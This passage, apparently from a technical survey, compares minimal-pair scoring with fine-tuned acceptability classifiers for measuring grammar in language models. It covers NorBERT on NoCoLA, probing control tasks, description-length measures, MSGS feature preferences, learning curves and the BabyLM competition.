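| NB-BERT | 93.8 → 95.2 | 89.2 → 92.4 | 97.1 → 95.2 |
| XLM-R | 91.4 → 92.5 | 85.3 → 88.2 | 92.6 → 90.1 |
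| NorBERT 3 | 94.6 → 94.9 | 91.0 → 92.0 | 87.1 → 83.7 |

In all three families, the larger model is better at inflection and word choice but worse at spelling. The fault in the PLL could produce this pattern, because a larger model may be better at guessing one piece of "fammilie" from the others, which would raise the misspelt sentence's score. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two NB-BERT models differ in more than size. Scoring the same pairs with Kauf and Ivanova's correction would test this directly.

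### Why NorBERT 1 does so badly as a classifier

Part of NorBERT 1's success on the pairs has little to do with grammar. It ranks first on only two types of error, punctuation and capitalisation. The English BERT gets 79% of the punctuation pairs and 83% of the capitalisation pairs right, so they require little knowledge of Norwegian. NorBERT 1 ranks fifth on inflection and sixth on word choice.

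But this can't explain the disagreement between the two tasks. On the minimal pairs, mBERT does worse than NorBERT 1 on all ten types of error, so it would be behind whichever types were counted. Yet as a classifier, it beats NorBERT 1 by more than 10 points.

Jentoft and Samuel suggest that NorBERT 1 may do well on the pairs because its pretraining text was relatively small and clean. That text doesn't seem to explain why the model is a poor classifier. For *NorBench*, Samuel and colleagues pretrained several copies of NorBERT 3 base, each on a single source. The copy trained only on newspapers, which make up most of NorBERT 1's training text, reached an MCC of 58.3 on NoCoLA, and the copy trained only on Wikipedia reached 54.1. Training on all the sources together gave 59.2. *NorBench* doesn't report pair scores for these copies, so it remains unclear whether clean text helps on the pairs.

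Failed training runs, like those that gave BERT a score of 0 on CoLA, are not the cause either. NorBERT 1's five runs have a standard deviation of only 1.7. If one of them had scored 0 and the others had been equally good, it would be about 18 or more. The training recipe could still suit NorBERT 1 badly every time. If so, the problem is oddly specific to acceptability, as a comparison with NorBERT 2 on other tasks in *NorBench* shows:

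| Task, after fine-tuning | NorBERT 1 | NorBERT 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names in text | 86.9 | 85.0 |
| Positive, negative or neutral sentence | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 72.5 | 76.6 |
| Acceptable or unacceptable sentence (NoCoLA) | 35.9 | 56.1 |

NorBERT 1 is less than 2 points behind on the second task, which uses the same kind of classifier as NoCoLA. So fine-tuning doesn't generally fail on this model.

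NorBERT 1's low MCC could come from the fine-tuning, the test format or both. The model may have learned Norwegian grammar in pretraining that fine-tuning on acceptability failed to make use of. The classifier also has to judge each sentence alone, while the pair method compares two versions of it. NorBERT 1 may contain enough information to rank "med" below "men" in the same sentence, but not enough to recognise a sentence with one wrong word without another version to compare.

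Ranking pairs, as in the polarity experiments, would help to separate these two explanations. If the fine-tuned NorBERT 1 rated both sentences of each NoCoLA pair and usually gave the corrected one the higher rating, its main difficulty would be with judging sentences one at a time. If it ranked the pairs much worse than the 90.83% it achieved before fine-tuning, the training would be the more likely cause. The test should use only pairs from sentences with no version in the training set, because the classifier might otherwise have memorized the corrected ones.

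## How much of the score comes from the training

Fine-tuning may have obscured grammar that NorBERT 1 learned in pretraining, but it can also teach a model grammar it didn't have. Researchers have run several experiments to measure how much pretraining and the fine-tuning labels each contribute.

### Arbitrary labels as a control

The problem is simplest with probes, because the language model stays frozen. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe that identifies parts of speech finds them in the model's representations or learns them from its own training data. To find out, they gave the probe a second task that has nothing to do with grammar, which they call a control task:

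1. For each word in the vocabulary, pick one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random.
2. Give the word that label wherever it occurs. "Run" might count as an adjective in both "they run" and "a long run".
3. Train a new probe of the same design on these labels, and test it on other sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on real parts of speech.

The result is the probe's selectivity:

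selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on arbitrary labels

Knowing grammar is no help with arbitrary labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from LSTMs:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
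| The same with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on parts of speech but by 21.6 on arbitrary labels, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. A selectivity of 4.5 shows that the network could have memorised the parts of speech, not that it did. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), interprets low selectivity the same way.

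Selectivity can also distinguish models with nearly equal accuracy. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors as input. ELMo's training seems to have added almost nothing to accuracy, but selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network. This suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

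The subtraction assumes that success on arbitrary labels comes only from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this, after its own method scored 74.48% on such labels even though it had looked like the most selective method in other tests. A word's representation usually identifies the word, and the word determines the arbitrary label, so a model that makes words easy to identify also makes the control task easier for any probe.

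It isn't obvious how to apply the method to acceptability, because a random label for a whole sentence doesn't carry over to new sentences the way a random label for "run" carries over to new sentences containing that word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gets around a similar difficulty when probing internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning. A probe might be able to guess a state's label from its position in the reasoning, so one of the controls gives all states at the same position the same random label. The equivalent for CoLA would be to give all sentences from the same source publication the same random label, which would test how well a classifier can recognise the publication.

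### Counting the labelled data a probe needs

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of help from the labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this help in bits. They imagine that Alice has a set of sentences with labels, Bob has the same sentences without labels, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as short a message as possible. Both have the model's representations. In the version they call the online code, the steps are:

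1. Alice sends a small first block of labels without any compression. With two possible labels, each costs one bit.
2. Alice and Bob each train an identical probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing.
4. They add the new block to the training data, train a new probe and repeat until Bob has every label.

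With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the length of the whole message is:

L = t₁ log₂ K − (sum of log₂ p over all later labels)

The invented example below has 1,000 acceptability labels and two language models. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| Block | Model A: p | Model A: bits | Model B: p | Model B: bits |
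|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 labels | none | 100 | none | 100 |
| Next 300 | 0.90 | 46 | 0.60 | 221 |
| Last 600 | 0.95 | 44 | 0.95 | 44 |
| Total | | 190 | | 365 |

Both probes end up equally good, so an accuracy test at the end would show no difference between the models. But the probe on model B needs more labels to get there, which makes its message almost twice as long.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with this measure. In each pair of numbers, the real parts of speech come first and the arbitrary labels second:

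| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Message length (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the arbitrary labels than on the real ones. This makes sense, since an arbitrary label depends only on the word, while the part of speech of "run" also depends on the context, which layer 0 leaves out. The message length still shows that the arbitrary labels are harder to learn. Of ten probe designs, eight were more accurate on the arbitrary labels at layer 0, but all ten gave a shorter message for the real labels.

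The method also distinguishes trained from untrained networks more clearly. In another part-of-speech test, a probe scored 97.8% on trained ELMo and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the word vectors, but the message for the random version was about 50% longer. The measure still depends on the labels, but unlike a final score, it accounts for how many of them the probe needs.

### The objection from information theory

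Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the question of whether a representation encodes grammar or the probe merely learned the task. They call it a false dichotomy. Their argument has two steps:

1. A model computes its representations from the sentence alone. Processing can lose information but never add any, so the representations can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does.
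2. If no two sentences get the same representations, it is possible in principle to recover the sentence from them. They therefore can't contain less information than the sentence either.

So the representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same is true of an untrained network, as long as it keeps all sentences distinct. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language rather than the model. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to prefer simple probes, since the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of the information present. They don't think a probe should lose credit for memorising either, because memorising is part of knowing a language.

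The proof is sound, but it assumes a probe that reads the representations in the best possible way. Real probes have to learn how to read them from a limited number of labels. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. For Turkish, their best probe on fastText left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech, and their best probe on BERT left 0.36. The proof implies that BERT contains at least as much of this information as fastText, and they attribute BERT's worse result to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages they tested.

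They conclude that researchers should define how easy information is to extract, but they don't offer a definition. Voita and Titov's message length is one candidate. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) takes a related approach and treats probing as a way to measure which patterns a representation makes easy to learn. For acceptability, the objection means that a classifier's success alone doesn't show much. It is more informative to compare how many labels the classifier needed with how many a classifier on an untrained network needs.

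### When two rules fit the labels

Fine-tuning changes every layer, so there is no fixed representation to examine. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, instead trained classifiers on labels that fit two different rules, one grammatical and one superficial, and checked which rule each classifier had picked up. Their collection of tests, MSGS (short for Mixed Signals Generalization Set), pairs four grammatical features with five surface features to make 20 tasks. Here is one of them:

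| Use | Sentence | Main verb ends in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase | yes | yes | 1 |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase | no | no | 0 |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children | yes | no | 1 |
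| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children | no | yes | 0 |

A classifier can get perfect results in training by following either the grammatical rule or the surface rule. On the test sentences, the two rules give opposite answers. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the classifier's answers and those of the grammatical rule. A score of 1 means the classifier always followed the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always followed the surface rule.

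The classifier might follow the surface rule only because it can't detect the grammatical feature. To check this, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on each feature alone, and excluded results where the MCC on this check was below 0.7. Most models passed, including most of those with little pretraining. Models pretrained on less than 100 million words did badly mainly at detecting adjectives and at distinguishing "Sue is eager to sleep" from "Sue is likely to sleep".

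"Learning Which Features Matter" (Warstadt et al., 2020) tested which rule RoBERTa models follow after training on examples whose labels fit both a grammatical rule and a surface rule. It compared 12 models pretrained for the study on 1 million to 1 billion words with the published RoBERTa, which had seen roughly 30 billion. The 12 models mostly followed the surface rule. The published model leaned towards the grammatical rule but still followed the surface rule much of the time. The choice also depended on the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length even when it predicted the label perfectly, but they readily used capital letters.

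The researchers then replaced a few of the 10,000 training sentences with ones that fit only the grammatical rule:

| Pretraining text | Such sentences needed before the grammatical rule begins to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | more than 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | few or none |

Ten to thirty sentences are probably too few to teach a model what a main verb is, so in the billion-word case they must mostly have determined which of two rules the model learned, when it could already have learned either. This is good evidence that labels can bring out knowledge from pretraining. It also means that a classifier's score can depend heavily on 0.3% of the labels, even when the pretrained model stays the same.

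The check on single features is less conclusive because it also uses thousands of labelled sentences, and a model could pass by learning the feature from them. Testing on new templates makes it unlikely that a model passes just by memorising the sentences. Models with less pretraining fail on some features, so the labels alone don't teach every feature. An untrained network would have been a useful addition to the 13 models.

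### How easily a model can extract a feature

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to predict which rule a classifier will follow. They used Voita and Titov's message length to measure how easy each feature is to extract, then divided the length for the surface cue by the length for the grammatical feature. A ratio above 1 means the grammatical feature is easier to extract.

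Lovering and colleagues created 20 sets of acceptability data on subject-verb agreement, polarity items and gaps. In one set, the noun right before the verb is singular in every acceptable sentence, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". A classifier could learn this cue and ignore agreement. Counterexamples such as "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" have the cue but are unacceptable. Starting from 2,000 sentences, they varied the share of counterexamples from 0 to 50% and recorded the lowest share at which the classifier became almost perfect.

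The easier the grammatical feature was to extract compared with the cue, the fewer counterexamples the classifier needed. The correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 (another pretrained Transformer) and −0.50 for GPT-2. BERT and T5 could learn all the grammatical features when there was no competing cue, so a failure didn't mean that they were unable to learn the feature. Lovering and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may not get a model to use a feature that was too hard to extract after pretraining.

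This could explain a case like NorBERT 1. The model could rank pairs well and still make a poor classifier if misleading cues were much easier to extract from it than the signs of a learner's error. Measuring message lengths for NorBERT 1 and NorBERT 2 on the same sentences would test this.

The correlation is less surprising than it looks, though, because Lovering and colleagues measured extractability by training all of the model's layers. They used a form of fine-tuning to predict the outcome of fine-tuning. They also note that they haven't shown extractability causes the classifier's choice. An online post, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, reports that the features that dominate in probes are only weakly related to those that dominate in fine-tuned classifiers. A probe on a frozen model may therefore be a poor guide to which features a fine-tuned classifier will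 rely on. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same bias in training with rewards, so it does seem to extend beyond labelled data.

### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

If fine-tuning mostly brings out existing knowledge, it should leave much of the model unchanged. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) reports roughly this. After fine-tuning, probes could still find the grammatical information from pretraining, and the changes were mostly in the top few layers. Representations also changed much more for sentences like those in the training data than for other sentences. This may partly explain why fine-tuned models do worse on CoLA sentences from unfamiliar publications.

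Whether information seems to survive fine-tuning depends on the probe used to test for it. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) compares probes trained before fine-tuning with new probes trained afterwards. Fine-tuning changed the top layers a good deal, especially as measured by the old probes. An old probe can fail because the information has moved to a different place in the representation, where a new probe would detect it.

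Fine-tuning doesn't always help. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) found one case in which it lowered performance on the task itself. In that case, fine-tuning had also pushed the training and test sentences further apart than in any other.

Given these results, fine-tuning is unlikely to replace what BERT learned in pretraining. It could still add to that knowledge, because a small change in the top layers could encode a new rule about, say, the verbs in CoLA.

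### Further training as the measurement

Chowdhury and Zamparelli (2019) measure the effect of training itself in *An LSTM adaptation study of (un)grammaticality*. They continued training a language model to predict the next word, using a small set of sentences that were either all grammatical or all ungrammatical. They expected grammatical sentences to improve the model's predictions more, because these would fit better with what it had already learned.

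The main test uses questions such as "Which people did activists love fighting for?" and the ungrammatical "Which people did fighting for appeal to activists?", along with relative clauses built in the same two ways. The table shows how much each kind of training raised the scores, compared with a model trained only on plain statements with similar vocabulary. The score is a log probability per word, corrected for how common the words are.

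| Trained on | Number of sentences | Good relatives | Bad relatives | Good questions | Bad questions | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good relatives | 160 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 4.66 |
| Bad relatives | 120 | 1.31 | 2.19 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 4.26 |
| Good questions | 200 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 2.28 | 1.19 | 4.95 |
| Bad questions | 150 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 1.14 | 2.03 | 4.28 |

As predicted, the grammatical sentences produced larger total gains. The gains on the other construction are the most interesting, because there the model can't just repeat what it was trained on. Training on grammatical questions raised grammatical relatives by 0.96, while training on ungrammatical questions raised ungrammatical relatives by 0.65.

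The grammatical training sets were a third larger than the ungrammatical ones, and the extra sentences alone could produce larger gains. The model also preferred long phrases after the verb even in plain statements, where both orders are grammatical. The grammatical questions and relative clauses also have this order.

In a second experiment, with sentences from CoLA, grammatical training worked better on three of five constructions, made no significant difference on subject-verb agreement, and worked worse on scrambled word orders. The imbalance was even greater here, with 6,029 grammatical training sentences and 2,532 ungrammatical ones. The idea is worth testing again with equal numbers, since the training itself uses no acceptability labels and the model does the task it was built for. Chowdhury and Zamparelli doubt that it could classify single sentences, and suggest using it to find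 out which constructions a model treats as similar.

### Bringing out knowledge or teaching it

There is a good case for training on some labels, because a test without them can miss knowledge that training brings out. A few labels may be enough for a classifier to discount word frequency and the other influences on a sentence's probability. In the 2018 experiments with CoLA, 300 were enough for much of the gain. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training.

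They propose a measure that builds on the online code. It takes the message length and subtracts what the same number of labels would cost with the finished classifier:

excess description length = message length − n × (average cost per new label after training)

In the invented example, suppose that both finished probes give each correct label a probability of 0.95. Encoding one label then takes 0.074 bits, and encoding a thousand takes 74 bits. The excess is 190 − 74 = 116 bits for model A and 365 − 74 = 291 bits for model B, so model B's probe had to learn more from the labels to reach the same result. If the labels are pure noise, the expected excess is zero, because nothing in the training labels helps to predict new ones.

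How the excess grows with the size of the training set can help distinguish the two cases. If the model already has the ability, a few examples may be enough to show which of several known rules applies, and later examples add little. If the task has many separate parts to learn, each new example can become more useful as the training set gets closer to covering them all, and the gains shrink only after that. Donoway and colleagues derive these patterns from simplified mathematical models and warn that a fast early gain can also come from learning the format of the answers. A CoLA classifier, for example, may first learn that most of the sentences are acceptable.

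Experiments on language models support the distinction. *Bits That Count*, from 2026, reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example can often bring out a large part of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from 2025, reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. So few parameters can hardly store a new skill, so most of it must already have been in the pretrained model.

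The same reasoning suggests several tests for an acceptability classifier:

| Test | If the labels bring out knowledge | If the labels teach it |
|---|---|---|
| Train on larger and larger samples | Most of the gain comes early | Gains continue as the labels cover more constructions |
| Leave one construction out of the labels | The classifier still judges it well | The classifier fails on it |
| Adjust only a few parameters | Little of the score is lost | Much of it is lost |
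| Delete the construction from the pretraining text | The score drops | The score hardly changes |

Most of these tests can mislead when used alone. A classifier may learn a simple rule from few labeled examples even if the rule is new to the model. It may also fail on a construction left out of its training examples because it learned a surface cue from the others, as in MSGS. BERT's uneven results on held-out polarity environments could reflect either such a cue or a gap in what BERT knows about grammar.

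The most direct test is to delete the construction from the pretraining text, as Jumelet and colleagues did with polarity items. If two models, one pretrained with the construction and one without, are then trained on the same labels, the difference between their scores measures how much the pretraining contributed. But each construction requires pretraining a new model, which takes a lot of computation unless the model and its training text are small.

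## Models trained on small corpora and the BabyLM competition

Small models take little compute to pretrain, so researchers can train many of them on different amounts of text and compare how minimal-pair and fine-tuned classifier scores change. If the two methods measured the same knowledge, both scores should rise at about the same amount of text.

### Learning curves for five kinds of test

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) reports that the scores rise at very different amounts of training data. The researchers used the 12 RoBERTa models from the MSGS experiments, where the training labels fit two rules at once. Three of these models were trained on 1 million words of Wikipedia and self-published books, three on 10 million, three on 100 million and three on 1 billion. For comparison, the researchers added the published RoBERTa,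 trained on about 30 billion words, and three copies with random weights.

The final version of the paper, from 2021, applies five kinds of test to every model:

- probes on ten tasks, such as identifying parts of speech
- the message length for the same tasks, using Voita and Titov's online code
- BLiMP's minimal pairs, scored by pseudo-log-likelihood
- LAMA, a set of over 50,000 factual statements with a blank to fill in
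- fine-tuning on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that includes answering yes-or-no questions about a passage

Zhang and colleagues then fitted a curve to each set of scores:

score after n words = P∞ − (P∞ − P₀) × e^(−α × n^β)

P₀ is the score without pretraining, P∞ is the level at which the curve flattens out, and α and β determine when and how steeply it rises. Each curve was rescaled to run from 0 to 1 so that all of them could be drawn on one chart. The chart therefore shows when the scores rise, but not how good they are.

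| Test | When the score rises |
|---|---|
| Probes | 90% of the possible gain comes with fewer than 20 million words |
| Message length | Mostly before 100 million words |
| BLiMP | Mostly between 1 million and 100 million words |
| LAMA | Fastest after 100 million words, slowing after a billion |
| SuperGLUE | Fastest after a billion words on most tasks, with little sign of levelling off at 30 billion |

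One of the ten probing tasks doesn't fit the pattern. It involves identifying what a pronoun refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the answer depends on common sense. Scores on this task rose clearly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words of training data. The test set is small and the results are noisy, but they suggest that scores can need more data to improve because of what the task requires, even when the method is the same.

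The BLiMP scores also vary a great deal by category. These are the percentages of correct pairs, averaged over the three models of each size (the 30-billion column is the published RoBERTa alone):

| Category | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | 30 billion | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement | 60.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 92.2 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 53.2 | 77.5 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
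| Filler-gap | 61.4 | 66.6 | 76.6 | 82.8 | 90.1 | 86.9 |
| Islands | 49.3 | 50.6 | 62.0 | 66.5 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
| Quantifiers | 65.8 | 61.3 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 69.8 | 86.6 |
| All of BLiMP | 58.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 88.6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models learn most of the grammar they tested from 10 to 100 million words. That is a fair description of agreement. For fillers and gaps and for islands, they put 90% of the possible gain between 1 million and 100 million words, but their scores don't support this. On islands, the models gained about 13 points in that range and almost 19 afterwards. Part of the later gain may come from other differences, since the published RoBERTa was also trained on news and web pages. Still, models learn different parts of grammar at different rates, and the learning curve for islands looks more like those of the parts learned late.

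Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why SuperGLUE performance improves so late. The first is that the tasks may require facts about the world, which take more text to learn. That can't be the whole explanation, because the LAMA curve rises more slowly after a billion words and the SuperGLUE curve doesn't. The second is that the models may learn the grammar early but not use it readily in fine-tuning, as the MSGS results had suggested. If so, one might expect message lengths to keep shrinking after probe accuracy levels off, and they didn't. But Zhang and colleagues measured message lengths on frozen models, and they acknowledge that fine-tuning the whole model, as Lovering and colleagues did, might produce a different result.

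They also cite a conflicting result from the developers of T5, who found that training on about 500 million tokens of text could be nearly as good as training on 34 billion for tasks like these. The T5 developers trained every model for the same number of steps, repeating the text when it ran out, whereas the 12 small RoBERTas stopped training once they no longer improved on held-out text. T5 also had about twice as many parameters as the largest RoBERTa in the comparison. So the late rise may partly reflect how the small models were trained.

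### A BERT trained on the British National Corpus

The British National Corpus contains about 100 million words of late twentieth-century British English, roughly nine tenths written and one tenth transcribed speech. Samuel and colleagues pretrained LTG-BERT, an improved version of BERT, on this corpus. It processed as many tokens during pretraining as the original BERT did, so it went through the corpus about a thousand times.

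| Model | Pretraining text | Fine-tuned tasks (%) | BLiMP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 3 billion words, Wikipedia and books | 87.8 | 84.2 |
| LTG-BERT, masking single tokens | 100 million words, Wikipedia and books | 87.8 | 82.0 |
| LTG-BERT, masking single tokens | British National Corpus | 88.2 | 83.4 |
| LTG-BERT, masking short spans | British National Corpus | 89.2 | 84.2 |
| LTG-BERT with random weights | None | 68.5 | 50.0 |

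The fine-tuned column averages four tasks from GLUE, an older collection of the same kind as SuperGLUE. None of the four is about acceptability.

Samuel and colleagues report both scores because supervised training skews the fine-tuned ones. In the last row, a model with no pretraining classified the sentiment of 82.2% of sentences correctly after fine-tuning, while its BLiMP score stayed at the level of guessing. We can therefore learn little about pretraining from a fine-tuned score of 88% unless we know what the same network would score without pretraining.

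The two scores can also move in opposite directions. One experiment replaced the model's relative word positions (how far apart two words are) with absolute ones (first word, second word). Accuracy on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, fell by 1.1 points, while the BLiMP score rose by 0.6. Samuel and colleagues suspect that absolute positions help the model estimate the probabilities of the first few words of a sentence. If they are right, the BLiMP score rose without the model getting any better at grammar.

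LTG-BERT is another reason not to treat Zhang and colleagues' learning curves as fixed. Their models trained on 100 million words averaged 78.4% on BLiMP, while LTG-BERT reached 82.0% with the same amount of text from similar sources. Switching to the carefully balanced British corpus added only another 1.4 points. A learning curve depends on the model and training recipe as well as the amount of text, and a better recipe than theirs was possible.

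### The BabyLM competition

BabyLM is a yearly competition, first held in 2023, to train the best language model on about as much language as a child encounters. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) estimate that a child has heard between 24 and 84 million words by age 12, and they rounded the upper figure up to 100 million to set the limit for the main track, Strict. A second track, Strict-Small, allows 10 million words. In the first round, everyone in these two tracks used the same text. More than half of it was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% was meant for children or suitable for them.

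The organisers score each entry on both kinds of test. In 2023, minimal pairs (BLiMP plus five new sets, mostly about questions and dialogue) counted for half of the total, fine-tuning on tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE for 30%, and MSGS for 20%. The organisers had hoped to avoid fine-tuning, but without it their small models did no better than chance on the GLUE tasks. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues concede that fine-tuning makes the test "more confounded than the zero-shot evaluations".

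The rules and the scoring have changed every year:

| Round | Rules | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Fixed text, any number of passes through it | As above |
| 2024 | Own text allowed within the word limit; a new track for text with images | MSGS dropped, pairs about world knowledge added |
| 2025 | About ten passes at most; a new track for learning from a larger "teacher" model | Comparisons with human behaviour added, fewer fine-tuned tasks |
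| 2026 | A new multilingual track; no separate tracks for images or teachers | Multilingual entries tested on English, Dutch and Chinese |

BabyLM's website and the call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), describe the 2026 changes. The call sets "Going beyond English" as the theme of the accompanying workshop.

In both of the first two rounds, one design won both Strict and Strict-Small. The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, is a version of LTG-BERT in which each layer draws on the output of all the layers before it. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, learns both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, give the second set of scores:

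| Round | Winner | Words of text | BLiMP (%) | GLUE tasks, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ELC-BERT | 10 million | 80 | 74 |
| 2023 | ELC-BERT | 100 million | 85 | 78 |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81.2 | 76.5 |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86.1 | 81.5 |

Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text, scored 84% on both BLiMP and the GLUE tasks in 2023. For GLUE, it was given examples in the prompt rather than fine-tuned. Contextualizer won the third 2023 track, which allowed extra material other than language, with 86% on BLiMP and 73% on the GLUE tasks.

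Increasing the training text from 10 million to 100 million words raised both the minimal-pair score and the fine-tuned score by 4 or 5 points in both years. The fine-tuned score therefore doesn't lag behind in this range, at least for the winning designs. The gap that Zhang and colleagues describe opens with more text than BabyLM covers.

The improvement from 2023 to 2024 is harder to interpret. Participants could choose better text in the second round, but the organisers had also adopted Kauf and Ivanova's correction for words that split into several tokens. That correction had raised other models' scores by up to 1.3 points, so it could account for the whole gain of about one point on BLiMP, though not for the rise in the GLUE scores. BabyLM's BLiMP scores aren't quite comparable with those in other papers, because the organisers leave out pairs containing words that are too rare in the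 training text.

Repetition was another problem. ELC-BERT went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, and its 10 million words more than 2,000 times, which no child does. In 2024, entries that used more computation did better on average. For 2025, the organisers therefore limited the words a model could process, counting repeats, to 1 billion in Strict and 100 million in Strict-Small. Under this limit, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, found no strong relationship between computation and scores in either track.

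The 2025 round had separate prizes for language tasks and for "human-likeness", which includes predicting how long people take to read each word:

| Track | Language tasks: winner | Score | Human-likeness: winner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Simple Diffusion | 58.4 | CLASS-IT | 20.4 |
| Strict-Small | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | MoEP | 31.5 |
| Learning from a teacher | BLM | 54.4 | BLM | 20.8 |

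These language scores are much lower than those of earlier years because the average includes harder tasks, such as tracking which objects are in which box. The organisers also retrained GPT-BERT under the new limit as a baseline, and its best version scored 63.0 in Strict, well above the winner. Some entries were comparable to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, but all of them scored below it on the fine-tuned tasks.

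### Do the two scores rank models alike?

The organisers plot BLiMP scores against GLUE scores. A rough calculation from the 2024 results gives a correlation of about 0.79 across the six leading models in the two text tracks and the two baselines. Without the two GPT-BERT models, which are far ahead on both measures, it drops to about 0.36. Eight models are too few for a reliable figure, and choosing models by their total score tends to weaken the correlation, because a model that does poorly on one measure must do well on the other to be included.

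In the Strict track, BabbleGPT beat MLSM by 8.3 points on BLiMP but lost to it by 3.1 on the GLUE tasks. Charpentier and colleagues discuss a different relationship, the correlation between performance on language tasks and human-likeness, which was positive in every track except Strict-Small.

### Grammar, world knowledge and the late curve

A late rise in SuperGLUE scores would be evidence that models learn grammar late only if grammar were the main limit on those scores. EWoK, BabyLM's test of world knowledge, is a helpful comparison because it also uses pairs and the same zero-shot method as BLiMP, but tests different content. In 2024, most entries scored close to 50% on EWoK. GPT-BERT scored highest, at 58.4%, though it was within 3 points of people on BLiMP. Many entrants had first reported EWoK scores of 60 to 70% because the scoring software always chose the same answer when two texts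 had equal probability. The organisers corrected this by breaking ties at random.

So 100 million words are enough for a good score on grammar but not on world knowledge, even without fine-tuning. This is the best reason to think the late rise in SuperGLUE scores reflects knowledge and reasoning more than grammar. It doesn't rule out the other explanation, that models have trouble using their grammar in fine-tuning. But the 2023 results on MSGS suggest that overcoming this trouble doesn't always take billions of words. ELC-BERT, trained on 100 million words, averaged 0.47, against 0.24 for the published RoBERTa, so it relied on grammatical rules more often.

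A fair comparison of the two methods would keep the grammatical content the same and change the method, the opposite of the EWoK test. BabyLM's fine-tuned tasks included CoLA in 2023, as one of about ten, but the organisers had dropped it by 2025. But the competition has produced most of what such an experiment needs. Since 2025, entrants have had to submit copies of their models saved at regular points in training, from 1 million words onwards. They also submit these copies' results on only the tasks that need less computation, and BLiMP scores rise steadily with the number of words. Fine-tuning each copy on CoLA with several random seeds, alongside an untrained network, would add a curve for classification on a task that is almost entirely about grammar.

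## Changing the words, the context and the templates

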